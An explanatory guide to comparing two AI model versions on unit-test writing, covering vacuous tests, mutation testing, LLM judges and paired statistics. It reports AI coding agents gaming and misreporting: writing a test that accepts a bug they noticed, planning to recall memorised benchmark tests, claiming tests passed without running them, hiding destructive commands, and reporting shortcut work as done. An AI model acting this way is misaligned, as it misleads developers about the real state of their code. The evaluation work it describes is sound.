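A development team can compare two model versions by giving both the same test-writing tasks and checking every test they write. The tasks can use code like the team's own, which a published benchmark may not resemble. Both versions need the same harness and the same method of detecting empty tests, because changing either can affect the result as much as a new model does.

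### Keep everything but the model the same

Each task should contain working code with its existing tests removed, a written description of what the code should do, and a request for tests. Both versions get the same prompt, tools, time limit, effort setting and harness release, and each run starts from a fresh copy of the project. The prompt should be the one the team uses every day. If the team adds a rule against empty tests only for the comparison, the results will measure how well each model follows that rule.

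The harness can affect even a comparison between two consecutive releases. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 90 test-writing tasks. An attempt passes only if the model lists its new tests accurately, the tests cover a set of required behaviours, and they fail when the code they test is broken. In the simple harness mini-SWE-agent, the pass rate rose from 36.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 43.3% with Opus 4.7, but in Claude Code it rose only from 36.7% to 38.5%. Either gain could be due to chance, because there were only 90 tasks.

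Raghavendra and colleagues also ran the Opus models from 4.1 to 4.7 on 30 of the tasks, and each release did better than the one before. This is encouraging evidence that test writing improved within one model line. But the pass rate falls both when a model omits a required test and when it writes an empty one, so a higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer empty tests.

### Run each test on working and broken code

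The most informative check is to run every test on the correct code, where it should pass, and then on deliberately broken versions, where it should usually fail. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, did this with 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed the human-written tests and asked three coding agents to write new ones. They then emptied the body of every function, and counted a test as vacuous if it passed on the original code and still passed on the emptied code. Separately, they put up to 120 small faults, or mutants, into each project to get a mutation score. These are averages across projects:

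| Author of the tests | Vacuous tests | Mutation score | Tests per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 13.5% | 81.8% | 299 |
| Grok 4.6 in Cursor | 12.3% | 77.6% | 162 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 8.1% | 72.4% | 47 |
| Human developers | 10.7% | 62.5% | 263 |

On the same projects, the agents' average vacuous rate was half a point below the human rate, a difference that could easily be chance. The averages in the table are slightly higher for the agents, probably because they don't all cover the same projects. Opus 5 had both the highest rate of vacuous tests and the highest mutation score, probably because it wrote six times as many tests as GPT-5.6 Sol. A team therefore needs both the vacuous rate and the mutation score. The study used one model per harness, so it doesn't compare model generations. Its prompt also told the agents not to write tests that assert nothing,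 so rates in everyday use may be higher.

The result depends on how the team empties the functions. In Python, Pasternak and colleagues made each function return nothing. In C++ and Rust, the emptied functions did nothing, raised an error or returned a default value. This may explain part of the gap between languages, such as the rise in Opus 5's vacuous rate from 10.1% in Python to 15.2% in Rust. The discount function, which takes 20% off a price, shows why. These are the results of seven Python tests on three emptied versions of it and on one mutant:

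| Test, for a price of 100 unless stated | Returns nothing | Returns 0 | Raises an error | Minus becomes plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| A result exists | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| The result is between 1 and 1,000 | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| A mock replaces the function | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Copied formula | fails | fails | fails | fails |
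| The result is 80 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| A price of 0 gives 0 | fails | passes | fails | passes |

If the emptied function raises an error, even a test with no assertion fails, so it looks sound. If the function returns nothing, that test passes and is exposed as empty, but the existence test still fails and looks sound. The existence test passes only when the function returns a default value such as 0. A team should therefore use at least two emptied versions. It also needs the mutants, because the range check fails on all three emptied versions and is still nearly useless.

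The last test in the table has the same results as the existence test, but it is sound because it would catch code that wrongly subtracts a flat 20 from every price. A test that passes on broken code is therefore worth a closer look, but it isn't necessarily empty.

Raghavendra and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. They replaced a function that processes incoming mail with one that only returns 0. GPT-5.4 had tested the original function with messages the program had already seen, and asserted that the result was 0 and the mailbox was unchanged. Those assertions also held on the broken code. The reference tests used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move. GPT-5.4's test could still be useful alongside a reference test, because it would catch code that processes old messages twice. The positive controls in *Doc2Harness* guard against the same problem.

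None of these runs exposes the copied formula. To catch it, some tasks should include a known fault and a clear description of the right behaviour. The team can then look for tests that pass on the faulty code and fail on the repaired code, as Charoosaei and colleagues did.

A model may notice a fault and still write a test that accepts it. In one run by Pasternak and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test that required an area of 8π for a radius of 2, when the right answer is 4π. Across 675 runs, 11.1% kept a wrong expected result like this one or an assertion so weak that it no longer checked the intended behaviour. The prompt required a passing suite and forbade changes to the code, so the model had little room to do better. A team's prompt should include instructions for handling a suspected fault,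 such as reporting it and leaving the failing test in place.

Testing mutants takes computing time. *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), a post from the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a five-minute test suite, which would take 83 hours to run on 1,000 mutants. Running the most relevant tests first, and the full suite only on mutants that survive, saves much of that time. Some mutants also can't be caught because they don't change what the program does. For example, if a number can never be negative, changing "greater than 0" to "not equal to 0" has no effect.

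The team should choose its list of mutants before either version writes a test. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found that a language model produces more useful mutants when it is given the existing tests and targets their gaps. That helps a team improve one suite, but in a comparison it would mean scoring each version on different mutants. The mutants should also suit the code. If a function calls other parts of the program, the list should include mutants that repeat or remove those calls, which Ning and colleagues used to expose weak checks on mocks.

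### Scan the tests, then have a judge read them

A simple script can find tests with no assertion, no check on a mock and no expected exception. It needs almost no resources, but it misses a test that asserts "true" and wrongly flags a test whose checks are in a shared helper function. It also can't distinguish a harmless mock from one that replaces the function under test. The search by Hora and Robbes has the same limit.

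An LLM judge can read the tests still unclassified after the runs and the scan, along with the code and its description. It can identify a copied formula or a useful test that happens to pass on emptied code. But it may accept a pointless test with a convincing name, and it can't determine whether a model calculated an expected value or pasted it from the program's output. Narrow yes-or-no questions help, such as "Would this test fail if the discount were 30%?" The judge shouldn't be told which version wrote a test, since it may rate work from its own model family more highly. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's version fixed.

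People should label a random sample of the tests without seeing the judge's answers. The sample must include tests the judge labeled as not vacuous, because some of those labels may be wrong.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a team gives an old and a new model the same 300 tasks and counts a task as a failure if the model writes at least one vacuous test. The old model fails on 36 tasks (12%) and the new one on 21 (7%). These invented results overlap as follows:

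| | New model fails | New model doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model fails | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Old model doesn't fail | 10 | 254 | 264 |
| Total | 21 | 279 | 300 |

The models differ only on the 25 tasks where the old one alone fails, called b here, and the 10 where the new one alone fails, called c. With n for the number of tasks, the calculation is:

- Fall in the rate = (b − c) / n = 15 / 300 = 5 percentage points
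- Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √34.25 / 300 = 1.95 points
- 95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 1.95 = 1.2 to 8.8 points

The interval is the range of decreases that fit the data reasonably well. It excludes zero, so the new model is probably better on tasks like these, but the improvement could be anywhere from slight to large.

Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 300), or 2.39 points, and an interval of 0.3 to 9.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation. The benefit depends on how many tasks both models fail. If the 36 and 21 failures had no tasks in common, the paired interval would be wider, at 0.1 to 9.9.

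McNemar's test is a second check. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models on grammar questions, with the formula (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). Here the result is 14² / 35 = 5.6, above the usual threshold of 3.84. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 1.8% of the time.

If the team had found the same proportions on only 100 tasks, the interval would run from a rise of 1.6 points to a fall of 11.6, and the team couldn't tell whether the new model was better. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If 30 of them come from one project, a single habit, such as misusing that project's mocks, could determine the results on all 30. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a version of the standard error for questions in related groups.

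Comparing more than two versions makes lucky results more likely. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues that ranking several models requires both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Three versions make three pairs, so the threshold drops to about 1.7%, and the 1.8% in this example would just miss it.

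### Correct for the judge's mistakes

Now suppose an LLM judge alone decided which of the 300 tasks contained a vacuous test. The team checks it against human labels and finds that it catches 80% of the tasks with a vacuous test, its sensitivity, and clears 97% of the sound ones, its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's rate with a formula that dates from 1978:

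Corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- Old model: (0.12 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.77 = 11.7%
- New model: (0.07 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.77 = 5.2%

The correction changes the new model's rate more because false alarms make up more of its total. Of the old model's 36 flagged tasks, about 28 have a vacuous test and 8 are false alarms. The new model also has about 8 false alarms, but among only 21 flagged tasks. After correction, the rate falls by 6.5 points instead of 5, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 11.5.

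The team only estimates the judge's accuracy, and that adds uncertainty to each rate. Write p for the flagged rate, r for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. If people have labelled m₁ tasks with a vacuous test and m₀ without, the standard error of the corrected rate is:

√(p(1 − p) / n + (1 − r)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + r² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With 100 labels of each kind, the old model's true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Treating the judge's accuracy as known would give a misleadingly narrow range of 7% to 16%. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples, and suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to decide where more would help most. When vacuous tests are rare, most of the labels (about 150 of 200 in this example) should go to sound tasks, because even a low false-alarm rate affects so many of them.

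These calculations assume that the judge is equally accurate on both versions, which may be wrong if the newer model writes more convincing empty tests. If the judge caught only 37% of the new model's empty tests, the corrected rate would be about 11.7% for both models, and the new model would be no better. People should therefore label samples from each version separately.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) favours another method, prediction-powered inference, which usually gives a narrower interval. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from the judge's overall rate. Lee and colleagues object that this can mislead when the labelled sample differs from the tests under study. Here, the judge overstates the old model's rate by only 0.3 points but the new model's by 1.8. A team that labelled only the old model's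 work would subtract 0.3 points from both rates and put the new model at 6.7% instead of 5.2%. The objection doesn't apply if the team labels a separate random sample from each version.

### Allow for chance, old tasks and silent updates

A model can write a good test for a function on one attempt and an empty one on the next. In *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of attempts across all types of task, but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. Each version should therefore try each task several times. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of research questions, applies McNemar's test to the majority result of three runs. With this method, a model that writes an empty test in one run out of three scores the same as one that never does. Comparing each task's average across runs preserves that difference. The sample size is still the number of tasks, so running 300 tasks three times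 gives a sample of 300, not 900.

It also helps to run the old version twice and compare it with itself. Any difference between the two sets of runs is noise, and a new version's gain should be clearly larger.

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so last year's results may not reflect how the old version works today. The team should run both versions in the same week, alternating between them, and record the exact model identifier and harness release. It should also log which model answered each request, since Fable 5.1 hands some requests to Opus 4.8. Repeating a few fixed tasks every month can reveal a change between releases.

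Tasks become less reliable once a model has trained on them, because it can then reproduce a project's original tests without working out what to check. Pasternak and colleagues renamed parts of the code and cut off internet access to reduce this risk, but GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes recognised the library and planned to use its recall of the original tests. Private code written after both versions finished training is safer. The team can keep its old tasks for continuity, add new ones at each release, and run both versions on all of them. If the new version improves only on the old tasks, it may have memorised them.

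### Count the tasks with no tests

A model can avoid writing empty tests by writing no tests at all. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a new test file. A vacuous rate can hide missing tests because it can't be calculated for a project that has none. Pasternak and colleagues leave a project out of an average when its score would require dividing by zero, so in their method missing tests would lower line coverage but not raise the vacuous rate.

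Suppose the old model wrote tests for all 300 tasks in the example, but the new one wrote none for 40 and a vacuous test for 21 others. The new model then has either no tests or a vacuous one in 61 tasks (20.3%), compared with 12% for the old model. If the team counted only the 260 tasks with tests, the new model's rate would be 8.1%, and it would appear to have improved. The team should report tasks with no tests separately and give each a mutation score of zero.

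Fewer tests aren't always worse. Raghavendra and colleagues found that stronger models wrote fewer but more precise tests. Their list of required behaviours separates precise short suites from incomplete ones, because a short suite can pass if it covers every behaviour on the list.

### A cheap set of tests for each release

The full comparison takes days of work, so a team may want to run something quicker first. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes sets of fixed tasks that one person can repeat whenever a new model appears. In the set for coding agents, each task consists of a small project and a one-line instruction. The agent can do the job the right way or take a shortcut that looks finished, and a hidden check shows which it did. Scoring compares the agent's changes on disk with what it told the user, using counts and fixed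 phrases instead of an LLM judge.

Parikh tested 14 configurations in September 2026: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and 11 models in the OpenCode harness. Each tried six scenarios three times, which cost about two dollars per configuration where Parikh could measure the cost. In their 12 working runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

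Results differed much more when the user insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along silently in six replies, but Codex did every time. In OpenCode, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave way without comment in all six of its replies, but in Gemini CLI it did so in only half of them. Parikh also counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did.

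Three runs per scenario can reveal a frequent habit but not a rare one. An agent that misbehaves in 20% of runs has about an even chance of behaving well in all three. An agent that behaves well in all of 12 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 22%. Gemini's results of three of six in one harness and six of six in the other could also differ by chance. Parikh adds that each behaviour has only one wording, and that public tasks can end up in training data.

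These scenarios measure shortcuts and honest reporting, not how often a model writes vacuous tests. But a team can add its own scenarios, such as asking the model to write tests for a small function, and score those tests with the emptied versions and mutants described above. Running each scenario more times would still be inexpensive.

### What companies do

Some companies already use mutation testing on real code. By late 2022, Trail of Bits was using its own tool in most of its audits of programs in Solidity, a blockchain language. Mutation testing led it to a serious flaw in the Arkis protocol that coverage figures had not revealed and that could have let attackers drain funds. The company makes the tools it describes, but the flaw is a concrete result. It also warns against simply telling an agent to write tests until they catch every mutant, because those tests may lock in the code's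 current behavior, including its bugs.

Meta also generates the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes ACH, a deployed tool that turns an engineer's written concern into realistic faults and then produces unit tests that catch them. A test that catches its target fault isn't empty, though it may check little else. Google has also reported success with mutation testing, according to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026).

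A small team can do something similar in an afternoon. In *Improving AI-generated tests using mutation testing*, a developer describes a web application with AI-written tests that reached 98% coverage after two rounds of AI review. The developer then asked a model in a new session to plan 40 realistic bugs without looking at the tests. The tests caught 30 of them.

Published release gates are harder to find. VirtusLab's *Mutation testing agent validation*, guidance from a software consultancy, recommends checking agents' tests with mutation testing before they enter shared code and suggests a score above 80%, but it doesn't document teams doing this. The threshold is demanding, since the human-written suites in the study by Pasternak and colleagues averaged 62.5%, though with a different set of mutants. A fixed threshold is also a weak way to judge an upgrade, because a suite can score above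 80% and still contain many empty tests, as Opus 5's results suggest.

All of these practices check the tests for a particular piece of code, not the model that wrote them. They can keep a weak test suite out of a project, but a team that wants to know whether an upgrade is worthwhile still has to run both the old and new versions of the model and compare them.
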